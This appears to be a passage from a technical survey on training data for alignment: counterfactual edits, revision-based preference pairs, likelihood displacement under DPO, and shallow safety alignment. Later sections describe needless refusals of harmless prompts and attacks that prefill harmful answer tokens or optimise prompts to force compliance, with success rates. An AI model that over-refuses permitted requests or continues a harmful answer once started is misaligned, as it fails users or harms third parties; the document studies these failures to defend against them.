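Pairs break the link between the label and every feature that the editors leave alone, including features that ought to count. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked out the consequences in a linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A text has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to it may change after training. In the training data,

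$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I).$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ measure how strongly each feature indicates the label, and both have length 1 here. A model fitted by least squares treats both kinds of feature alike, so it learns the weights $\tfrac{1}{3}[\mu_r, \mu_s]$. The ideal model ignores the spurious features and has the weights $\tfrac{1}{2}[\mu_r, 0]$.

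A complete edit flips the label, moves every robust feature to its typical value under the opposite label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Fitting least squares to the originals and edits together then gives exactly the ideal weights.

Now suppose that the editors change only some of the robust features, $x_{r1}$, and never touch the rest, $x_{r2}$. The untouched features lose their link to the label just as the spurious ones do. With $a = \lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2$, the fitted weights are

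$$\Big[\tfrac{1}{1+a}\,\mu_{r1},\; 0,\; 0\Big].$$

Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's, on test data where the spurious features have nothing to do with the label. Without any edits the error is $\tfrac{1}{6}$. With incomplete edits it is

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

which is worse than $\tfrac{1}{6}$ whenever $a$ is below 0.5. The published threshold is 0.767, but the proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features. The conclusion survives the correction, though over a narrower range.

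Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza. A hypothesis can contradict it by getting the verb wrong ("drinking") or the number wrong ("three children"). We set the cue strengths at 0.6 for the verb, 0.8 for the number, and 1 for the length of the hypothesis, which is a spurious cue. The last column gives the share of new examples that each model labels correctly.

| Training data | Weight on verb | Weight on number | Weight on length | Error | Correct |
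|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 76% |
| Edits change verb and number | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Edits change only the verb | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 | 73% |
| Edits change only the number | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.110 | 79% |

If editors always change the verb, the model learns to ignore numbers and does worse than one trained without any edits. If they always change the number, the model ignores verbs but still does better than the one trained without edits, because numbers are the stronger cue. Both comparisons are for new examples in which length, the spurious cue, is irrelevant. If length pointed the opposite way instead, the model trained without edits would fall to 50%, while the model that uses only verbs would stay at 73%.

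Joshi and He then sorted the real inference edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. They trained a comparison model on a similar number of unedited examples. The table shows accuracy on test sets that each contain one type of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
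| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.3 |

Training on one narrow type of edit helped with that type and hurt with the others. Training on insertions lowered the score on negation by 14 points, although the negation test set has only 80 examples. Training on whole-phrase replacements, a broader category, did less harm.

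Narrow edits don't always do harm. On yes/no questions about a passage, training on word replacements raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. When Joshi and He similarly limited edits to a tenth of 7,000 inference examples, most of the harm and most of the benefit disappeared. Adding more types of edit was a more reliable remedy. With the total held at 1,400 examples, it steadily improved accuracy on a separate inference dataset with more varied sources.

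### Where the pairs disappointed

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared editing old examples with the usual alternative, collecting new ones. The researchers used two sets of 8,300 natural language inference examples, one with edits and one without. On the more varied dataset, RoBERTa did no better with edits than with ordinary examples, probably because minimal edits repeat most of the original's words. The set with edits contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set. Adding edits to the 1,700 originals did help, but so would almost any extra data. Huang and colleagues still thought edited pairs were valuable as tests, which researchers call contrast sets.

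The models trained on edits also did worse when a hypothesis contained a harmless negation. Joshi and He found that workers often create contradictions by adding "not" or "no", so the edits, though meant to remove spurious correlations, tied negation to contradiction even more tightly than the originals had. On examples built to expose this shortcut, accuracy was 49.6% with edits and 57.5% without.

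Better pretraining also shrank the benefit. On the more varied dataset in Joshi and He's comparison, edits raised BERT from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa from 73.8% to 70.0%. Current models are far stronger than either and may already use most of the features that a small set of edits could teach.

Labels for sexism and hate speech come closer to values because they are judgements about harm. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, replaced part of the training data with edited examples and kept the total size fixed. They scored BERT by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights both labels equally. On posts from a new source, the edited examples raised the score from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. On posts from the original source, they lowered it from 0.84 to 0.81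 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech.

However, 79% of the sexism edits added or removed a gendered word. In one, "Females should not commentate on sport" became a complaint about AI commentators. The edits also went only from sexist to non-sexist. A classifier could therefore do well on the pairs by treating any mention of women as a sign of sexism.

A follow-up suggests that this is roughly what happened. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested the classifiers on posts, some of them harmless, that contain gendered or identity words. Training on edits raised the share of harmless posts that BERT labelled sexist from 16% to 37%. It also lowered the share of sexist posts that BERT missed from 64% to 33%, so BERT had become more likely to label these posts sexist whether or not they were.

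For hate speech, the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 36% to 43% on one test set but fell from 24% to 8% on another. The hate speech edits were more varied. Over half of them changed an emotional word, which probably helped the classifier recognise that "I absolutely adore Muslims" isn't hateful. When the researchers trained only on edits that changed an identity word, false alarms went up. Training on an equal mix of those edits and others brought false alarms down again without lowering the overall score.

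### Looser edits and automatic editors

If minimal edits are too uniform, one remedy is to let the editor change more. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) extracts the main concepts, mostly nouns, from a review sentence and has a language model steered towards the opposite sentiment write a new sentence containing them. In one example, a player "can't wait to buy" a game for a console. The new sentence still mentions the console, but the player now can't recommend the game. An older method that swaps words for their opposites only changed the opening "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", so the review stayed positive.

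Training on these looser versions beat the other automatic methods on nearly every test. It also beat training on minimal human edits on most of the tests with new kinds of text, though the human edits worked better on test sets that people had edited. The new sentences still had to be fairly similar to the originals to be useful.

*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) uses a search system to choose how to vary a question. Given a question about the captain of an Australian football club, the system also finds passages about the club's reserve team or about earlier seasons. A second model writes a question that each passage answers. A filter keeps only the questions for which at least five of six models give the same answer, then selects the one closest in wording to the original. Adding 90,000 such questions to 90,000 originals raised accuracy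 on biomedical questions from 35.9% to 42.9%. Adding the same number of questions about random passages instead lowered it to 32.6%, so the gain did not come from the extra data alone. About a quarter of the generated examples were still faulty after filtering.

A more basic problem is that automatic editors often fail to flip the label. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, used three systems to make sexist and hateful posts harmless, and harmless posts sexist or hateful. Given a post by someone who dislikes female engineering teachers, one of the older systems only replaced "engineering" with "managers". A classifier trained on that edit as a harmless example learns to treat the sexist part as harmless. Human edits produced the best hate speech classifiers on new data, with ChatGPT's edits close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits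 worked best, which again suggests that variety helps.

Newer methods that use language models tend to start from the features they are meant to neutralise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a system that finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to one label and has a language model rewrite the premise so that the same phrase appears under conflicting labels. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into short statements of fact before altering it, to weaken several spurious correlations at once.

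*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach, rewriting the spurious feature and keeping the label. In its hospital example, certain doctors see certain conditions, so a classifier can learn to diagnose patients from a doctor's writing style. A language model rewrites each note in the style of the other doctors, and the diagnosis stays the same. As long as the rewriting preserves the medical content, this cannot teach a classifier to ignore a symptom that the editors forgot. But the developer must know what the spurious feature is, which label-flipping edits do not require.

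*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of answer pairs to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The rewrite often changes other things too. For example, a more accurate answer may also be longer. For the second kind, the researchers therefore match pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, since both are equally useless as answers to it. This teaches the reward model not to reward length alone.

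On the safety questions in a standard benchmark, the best version chose the better answer 87.1% of the time, compared with 77.5% for an ordinary reward model. Every version trained with some kind of tie outperformed the one trained without ties.

### What the editors never change

A language model that decides whether to refuse a request is classifying it, and can pick up spurious correlations as other text classifiers do. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces needless refusals to similarity between prompts. Each training step that makes the model more likely to refuse a toxic prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts it represents similarly, whether or not they are harmful. During training, the probability of refusing ordinary prompts temporarily reached about 10%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the harmless wording that remains after the openly harmful words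 are removed from a training prompt. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to this leftover wording than the harmless requests it accepted.

Contrast pairs can help here if they vary the request. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion. Adding such pairs to the training data sharply reduced false refusals near the boundary. For the tenant, the pair would be a request to hide the cat from the landlord and a request to tell the landlord about it. Every version in a revision trajectory answers the same prompt, so a developer has to write the second request separately.

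Training on revision trajectories can teach the wrong lesson if the revisions always make the same change. Suppose the draft in every training example invents a repair and the approved version removes it. These examples provide good evidence that invented repairs are bad, but none about a message that mentions a real plumber's visit to keep the landlord away from the cat. If the approved versions also always offer an extra deposit, the model may learn to offer deposits. The revisions need to correct deception by omission as well as false statements, and to replace both with different kinds of honest answers.

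## Building preference pairs from revisions

A draft and its revision can serve as a contrast pair for preference training, with the revision as the better answer and the draft as the worse one. Classifiers have been trained on similar pairs, such as a film review and an edited version of it. Training on pairs of drafts and revisions has produced large gains on general benchmarks. But when two answers are too alike, preference training can make the better one less likely, and in one safety experiment it more than halved a model's refusal rate.

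### Why a draft and its revision make a pair

Developers usually obtain preference pairs by ranking separate attempts. In *Ministral 3* (2026), for example, the model in training writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. Two separate attempts can differ in many ways at once, and each might be better in some respect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators who ranked pairs of this kind agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

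A revision differs from its draft in fewer ways than two separately written responses differ from each other, and most of the differences are changes a reviewer wanted. If the model in training wrote the draft, the rejected response is also an example of that model's own behavior.

DPO has a further property that suits revisions: any opening that the two answers share drops out of the loss. Write $d_t(y)$ for the change in the log-probability of token $t$ since training began:

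$$d_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the answers first differ at token $k$. Before that point, each token and everything preceding it are identical in both answers, so the terms are identical and cancel:

$$\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) = \sum_{t \ge k} d_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \ge k} d_t(y_l).$$

If both messages to the landlord begin "Hi Maria, about Thursday's inspection", the loss doesn't directly train those words. It applies from the point where the messages differ, where one includes a made-up damp treatment and the other mentions the cat. Supervised fine-tuning on either message would also train the greeting.

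Matching words after the first difference don't cancel. Both messages might end "Let me know what suits you", but that sentence follows a lie in one and a request in the other, so the model gives it different probabilities. A correction near the end of a long answer therefore produces a more focused signal than one in the first line.

### Contrastive revisions

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make preference pairs with a method they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). GPT-4-turbo revised answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging. In one example, the draft counts two Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision corrects the count to three while keeping the draft's outline.

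To test whether revision mattered, they built four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts and trained the same model on each. The table shows two measures of how closely the paired answers match: the share of distinct tokens they have in common and the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The last two columns give the gain, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

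| Worse and better answer | Shared tokens | Character changes | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, GPT-4-turbo's revision of it (CLAIR) | 43.1% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two answers from the model, ranked | 39.1% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked | 18.1% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| Model's answer, GPT-4-turbo's own answer | 24.4% | 1,607 | −5.00 | +2.45 |

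The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap between the 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4-turbo. However, it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, and the average gain across all 18 was 2.93 points. It also required replacing DPO with a new loss, APO-zero. On a later version of the benchmark, CLAIR's lead over ranked pairs of the model's own answers shrank, with best gains of 5.95 points for CLAIR and 5.35 for the ranked pairs. The ranked pairs did better than CLAIR on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers.

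In the control, shown in the last row of the table, GPT-4-turbo also wrote the better answer but did not see the draft, so the two answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality. Even at its best checkpoint, DPO on these pairs left the model 5 points worse than before.

On the later version of the benchmark, supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4-turbo's independent answers alone gained up to 5.05 points, while fine-tuning on the CLAIR revisions alone gained only 2.70, so the independent answers weren't poor training data in themselves. With DPO, however, the CLAIR pairs gained 5.05 points and the control pairs lost 3.10. The revisions were the better training data only when paired with the original drafts. This is good evidence that a draft can carry information that training only on final answers discards, although the benchmark tests knowledge and reasoning rather than values.

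### Pairs from a trained reviser

A small model may not learn much from a strong model's answers because they are too unlike its own. *ReAlign* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a separate reviser with 8 billion parameters to improve the answers of models with 1 to 3 billion. The reviser first learned to turn the worst of several answers into the best. Then, given a middling answer, it learned to prefer a slightly better one over a slightly worse one.

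Unlike CLAIR, they put the small model's draft in the prompt and pair a better revision of it with a worse one. The model thus practises revising, as in editor training, but with a preference loss. The table gives a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rates against an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The untrained model scored 20.0%.

| Training pairs | Draft in the prompt | Win rate |
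|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | No | 33.2% |
| Strong models' answers | No | 45.7% |
| Reviser's answers | No | 48.0% |
| Reviser's answers | Yes | 47.6% |
| Model's own answers, plus reviser's | No | 47.7% |
| Model's own answers, plus reviser's | Yes, for the reviser's | 50.2% |

In this test the model answers directly, without a draft, so the fourth row shows that practice in revising can improve first answers, which the editor-training loss does not guarantee. Part of the gain may come from a supervised fine-tuning warm-up, but a baseline with only supervised fine-tuning reached just 27.6%. Putting the draft in the prompt did not help by itself, but it added 2.5 points when the training data also included pairs of the model's own direct answers.

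Chen and colleagues also had the trained models revise their answers once. A 3-billion-parameter model with only supervised fine-tuning improved its win rate from 50.0% to 81.2% by revising. After the full method, the model's first answers had a win rate of 84.2%, and revising them brought no improvement. The model had apparently learned to do on its first attempt what had previously taken a revision. The 84.2% figure is somewhat inflated because the reward model that judged this test had also ranked the training data.

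A reviser the same size as the model it helped worked almost as well as a larger one. With GPT-4o as judge, the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate was 35.9% with a 3-billion-parameter reviser and 36.1% with the larger one.

### When the better answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to write the better answer. Suppose the honest letter starts with a log-probability of −10 and the deceptive draft with −11. After some training, the letter is at −12 and the draft at −20. The gap between them has grown from 1 to 8, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. But the model is now about 7 times less likely to write the letter than before training.

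The draft has become about 8,000 times less likely, and the probability that both answers have lost must shift to other responses. The training loss does not determine which ones, so it might shift to a politer version of the letter or to a story about a broken boiler.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. It can be catastrophic even when the training data is a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely.

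This can happen because of how a model chooses its next token. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and it has another list for every token it could write. It scores each token by taking the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. Whatever the two tokens' lists have in common cancels out, and what remains may point towards a third token's list.

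In this invented example, each vector's first entry measures how negative a word is, and the second measures how ordinary the word is as a reply. The push is in the direction $(2,1)-(3,0)=(-1,1)$.

| Token | Its list | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86% |

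"Never" is more negative than "No", so pushing the model away from "Never" also pushes it away from negativity, and "Yes" gains most. "No" still goes from 17 times as likely as "Never" to about 126 times, which is all the loss requires. In a real model, training also changes the tokens' own lists.

### A measure of similarity inside the model

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ be the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of an answer, and let $S(y)$ be the sum of these over the whole answer. Then

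$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle S(y_w), S(y_l) \rangle - \lVert S(y_w) \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, which is large when the answers' embeddings point the same way. The second term subtracts the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, and the theory predicts that training on them will tend to lower the preferred answer's probability. The score also tends to rise when the rejected answer is longer, so Razin and colleagues divided each sum by the number of tokens in its answer when filtering data.

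The prediction was tested on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The preferred answers' log-probability fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict displacement in these tests.

Their safety experiment is more directly about values. They tried to make models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs instead lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models' rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

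For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Llama initially refused in two slightly different ways, but it wrote the email after training on that pair of refusals.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on these raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave a similar result, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so the two responses differed in the behaviour the researchers wanted to change.

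Filtering reduced displacement but did not stop it. The log-probability of Llama's preferred answers fell by an average of 27.7, compared with 48.1 without filtering. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss raised the log-probability by 28.6 but improved the refusal rate less than filtering did. A developer who tracks only the probability of the preferred answers could therefore choose the less effective remedy. It matters more whether the probability moves to other refusals or to harmful answers.

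One pair in the landlord trajectory may carry the same risk. Neither the curt refusal nor the honest letter helps with the deception, so ranking the letter above the refusal does not directly discourage the lie. If training makes the refusal less likely, some of that probability could shift to the lie about the damp treatment. Pairing the lie with the letter avoids this weakness because the two answers differ in honesty. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of revision for displacement.

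### Similar wording and similar meaning

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend pairs that differ as little as possible, whereas Razin and colleagues recommend pairs that are clearly distinct. These recommendations are more compatible than they sound, because D'Oosterlinck's group measured similarity by wording and Razin's group measured it by the model's representations. "I'll help you hide the cat" and "I won't help you hide the cat" share almost all their words but describe opposite behaviour, while two refusals can share few words and still not differ in any way that matters for safety.

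Filters based on wording can therefore miss harmful pairs. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events, discards pairs whose wording overlap exceeds 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. This filter removes near-duplicates but would keep a pair of differently worded refusals. The paper also requires a minimum gap between the two answers' quality scores, which would remove some of those pairs.

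CLAIR's revisions are also larger than the method's name might suggest, averaging more than 1,100 character changes. They usually improve several things at once, and most of the changes serve the reviser's purpose. A good pair probably needs a clear difference in the behaviour the developer cares about and few differences elsewhere. This is only a plausible way to reconcile the two groups' findings, since neither group computed CHES scores for CLAIR's pairs. Small edits can also be harmful. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier controlled experiments found displacement when the answers differed by only a few tokens.

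### Anchored losses

The other part of the reconciliation is the loss. Several alternatives to DPO take account of whether the better answer itself becomes more likely, as well as its lead over the worse one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their versions anchored preference optimization, or APO. With $r(y)=\beta\,\Delta(y)$, the loss behind CLAIR's best result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(r(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(r(y_l)\big).$$

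APO-zero has separate terms for raising the probability of the better answer and lowering that of the worse one. At the start of training, the two terms push equally hard, as they always do in DPO, so APO-zero changes the model in the same direction as DPO. As the worse answer becomes less likely, the push against it weakens. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that push has less than a fifth of its original strength once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 30. The push in favour of the better answer weakens only as that answer's own log-probability moves away from its starting value.

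DPO-Positive keeps the DPO loss but adds a penalty whenever the better answer falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta(y_w))\big]\Big).$$

A simpler option is to add a supervised fine-tuning term for the better answer. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write useful peer-review comments, adds this term with a small weight. The table shows each loss for the earlier example and for a healthier case in which the letter's lead grows by the same amount.

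| Loss, with $\beta=0.1$ | At the start | Letter falls by 2, lie by 9 | Letter rises by 2, lie falls by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DPO plus SFT term, weight 0.2 | 2.69 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.16 | −0.17 |

DPO cannot distinguish the two outcomes. DPO-Positive and the SFT term both score the first outcome as worse than no training, though the SFT term does so only if its weight is above about 0.145. APO-zero still scores the first outcome as an improvement, but a slightly smaller one. None of these losses guarantees that the letter becomes more likely, because training against the lie can still make the letter less likely through the parameters they share.

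Raising the better answer is not always desirable. If the model can already write something better, imitation makes it worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore also propose APO-down,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma\big(r(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big),$$

which lowers both answers and lowers the worse one more. It was the best loss for the pairs from other models, where weaker models had written about 80% of the preferred answers. With CLAIR's pairs, whose revisions came from a much stronger model, it reduced the benchmark score by an average of 5.22 points. A developer has to know how the revisions compare with the model's current answers before choosing between the two.

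Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering out similar pairs discards useful comparisons. Their method makes small random changes to the model's parameters, checks whether each change makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, and combines the yes-or-no results into an update. They report better win rates than existing methods, and changes in the answers' probabilities consistent with less displacement. The approach could suit revision data, where a one-sentence correction may be valuable because so little else changes.

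### Drafts, intermediate versions and final rewrites

CH-Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between training on final outputs alone and training on revision steps. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, such as a factual error or a confusing sentence. The same model then rewrote the answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. This produced 277 annotated responses and 1,303 edits.

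Annotating two answers this way took 455 seconds on average, only slightly longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better one, because the annotators had to read both answers closely in either case. The choice produces one preference pair, and the highlighted passages add about nine more.

The researchers trained the model on several kinds of data. For each kind of pair, they tried four losses (DPO, DPO-Positive, APO-zero and APO-down) and kept the one that did best on validation data. Four people then compared the resulting models' answers on 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4-based judge did the same for 138. The table gives Elo ratings, which are higher for models that win more of their comparisons.

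| Training data | Number of examples | Human Elo | GPT-4 judge's Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on final rewrites | 277 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Draft against first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| First-against-last pairs | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Adjacent pairs, equal number | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All adjacent pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

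Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the final rewrites alone did not improve the model, while training on the same rewrites paired with their drafts raised its human rating by 235 points. On the usual Elo scale, the best model would beat the SFT model in about 81% of comparisons. SFT may have failed partly because the model had written the rewrites itself, so they were already fairly probable and it had little to learn from imitating them. All the preference-trained models except the one trained on ordinary pairs also had more training, because they started from the SFT model.

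The intermediate versions made much less difference. Using all the adjacent pairs instead of only the first and last answers added 22 points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, and the gain was not statistically significant. With equal numbers of pairs, adjacent pairs scored 8 points higher with the human judges and 15 points lower with the GPT-4 judge.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little from the intermediate versions under DPO. For the landlord trajectory, the leads in the two adjacent pairs add up to

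$$[\Delta(y_1)-\Delta(y_0)] + [\Delta(y_2)-\Delta(y_1)] = \Delta(y_2)-\Delta(y_0).$$

The curt refusal is the better answer in one adjacent pair and the worse answer in the other, so at the start of training the pushes on it cancel, leaving only the push from the first-against-last pair. The adjacent pairs have an effect of their own only once the model has learned one comparison better than the other.

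This argument does not apply to APO-down, which CH-Wang and colleagues selected for every kind of revision pair. At the start of training, APO-down only lowers the probability of the worse answer in each pair. Adjacent pairs would therefore make both the lie and the curt refusal less likely, whereas a first-against-last pair would make only the lie less likely. Even so, the intermediate versions brought no clear benefit in the experiment.

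The choice of edits had a larger effect than the number of steps. A model trained on pairs of the draft and its first edit scored 95 points below one trained on an equal number of adjacent pairs from the whole sequence, even though the versions in every pair differed by a single edit. The revising model worked from left to right, so its first edit always corrected the earliest marked fault. Used alone, these first edits may have the same weakness as the narrow, incomplete edits that misled text classifiers.

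CH-Wang and colleagues warn that plain DPO on adjacent pairs could cause training to collapse, as we would expect if nearly identical answers cause displacement. They also doubt that every edit improves the answer, because a half-revised text can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

The study measured the quality of answers about documents and did not test values. Annotators could object to toxic wording, but most of the reasons on their list concerned accuracy, relevance and style, and none of the tests gave the model an incentive to deceive or harm anyone. To adapt the procedure to values, researchers could ask annotators to mark passages that mislead a third party. Annotators would also need a way to mark what an answer leaves out. The existing list already includes "It feels generic or incomplete", which describes the curt refusal well.

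## Teaching a model to recover after a harmful start

Most revision data contain finished drafts, but a deployed model writes one token at a time and normally can't delete what it has written. If its message to the landlord opens with the false claim about damp treatment, each word of the lie makes the next more likely. Ordinary safety training does little to stop the model from continuing because it mainly changes how answers begin. Training on examples that recover from a harmful start makes models much better at stopping partway through a harmful answer, but the evidence that it also makes them begin well is weaker.

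### Why safety training stops at the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named this problem shallow safety alignment. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, it began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Any model trained on ordinary text has learned how such a sentence continues, so safety training can appear to succeed after changing only the first few tokens.

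They then gave both models the text of harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each position. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that, so once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would. The chat model almost never gave a harmful answer on its own, but it gave one 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens and 57.0% of the time when they supplied the first forty.

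The probability of a harmful answer $h$ has two factors, one for its first token and one for the rest:

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can bring the product to zero by eliminating only the first factor, leaving the second at 1. A developer who only counts harmful answers would then see a perfect score.

Qi and colleagues blame gaps in the training data. People who write example answers don't start with harmful text and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it no longer produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that both supervised fine-tuning and DPO concentrate their updates on early tokens throughout training. Li, Li and colleagues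 (2026), in *TRACE*, prove that in preference training, a model can increase the better answer's lead by making one token of the worse answer less likely, while later tokens remain as dangerous as before. DPO on the lie and the honest letter might therefore teach the model only to avoid the lie's opening words.

This strengthens the case for training on revision steps, because approved answers alone give a model no practice in leaving a bad beginning.

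### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues' remedy starts from a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They keep the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and train the model to refuse from there, with the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

In half of the examples $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. For the tenant's request, the text might then read "Hi Maria, the flat is having a damp I can't help with this." People would never write that, and models rarely would. Training on such a text amounts to chain training on a trajectory whose draft breaks off early, is excluded from the loss and has no critique.

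The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these triplets, together with its original answers to harmless requests. The table shows how often several kinds of attack produced harmful answers afterward.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimising the prompt to force a compliant opening | 36.5% | 18.4% |
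| Changing the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In the last two attacks the model writes the whole answer itself, so the training also helped in situations unlike the one it imitates. Some of the gain may come from the ordinary refusals in the training mixture, because the comparison is with the model before any extra training. Helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate on general requests dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

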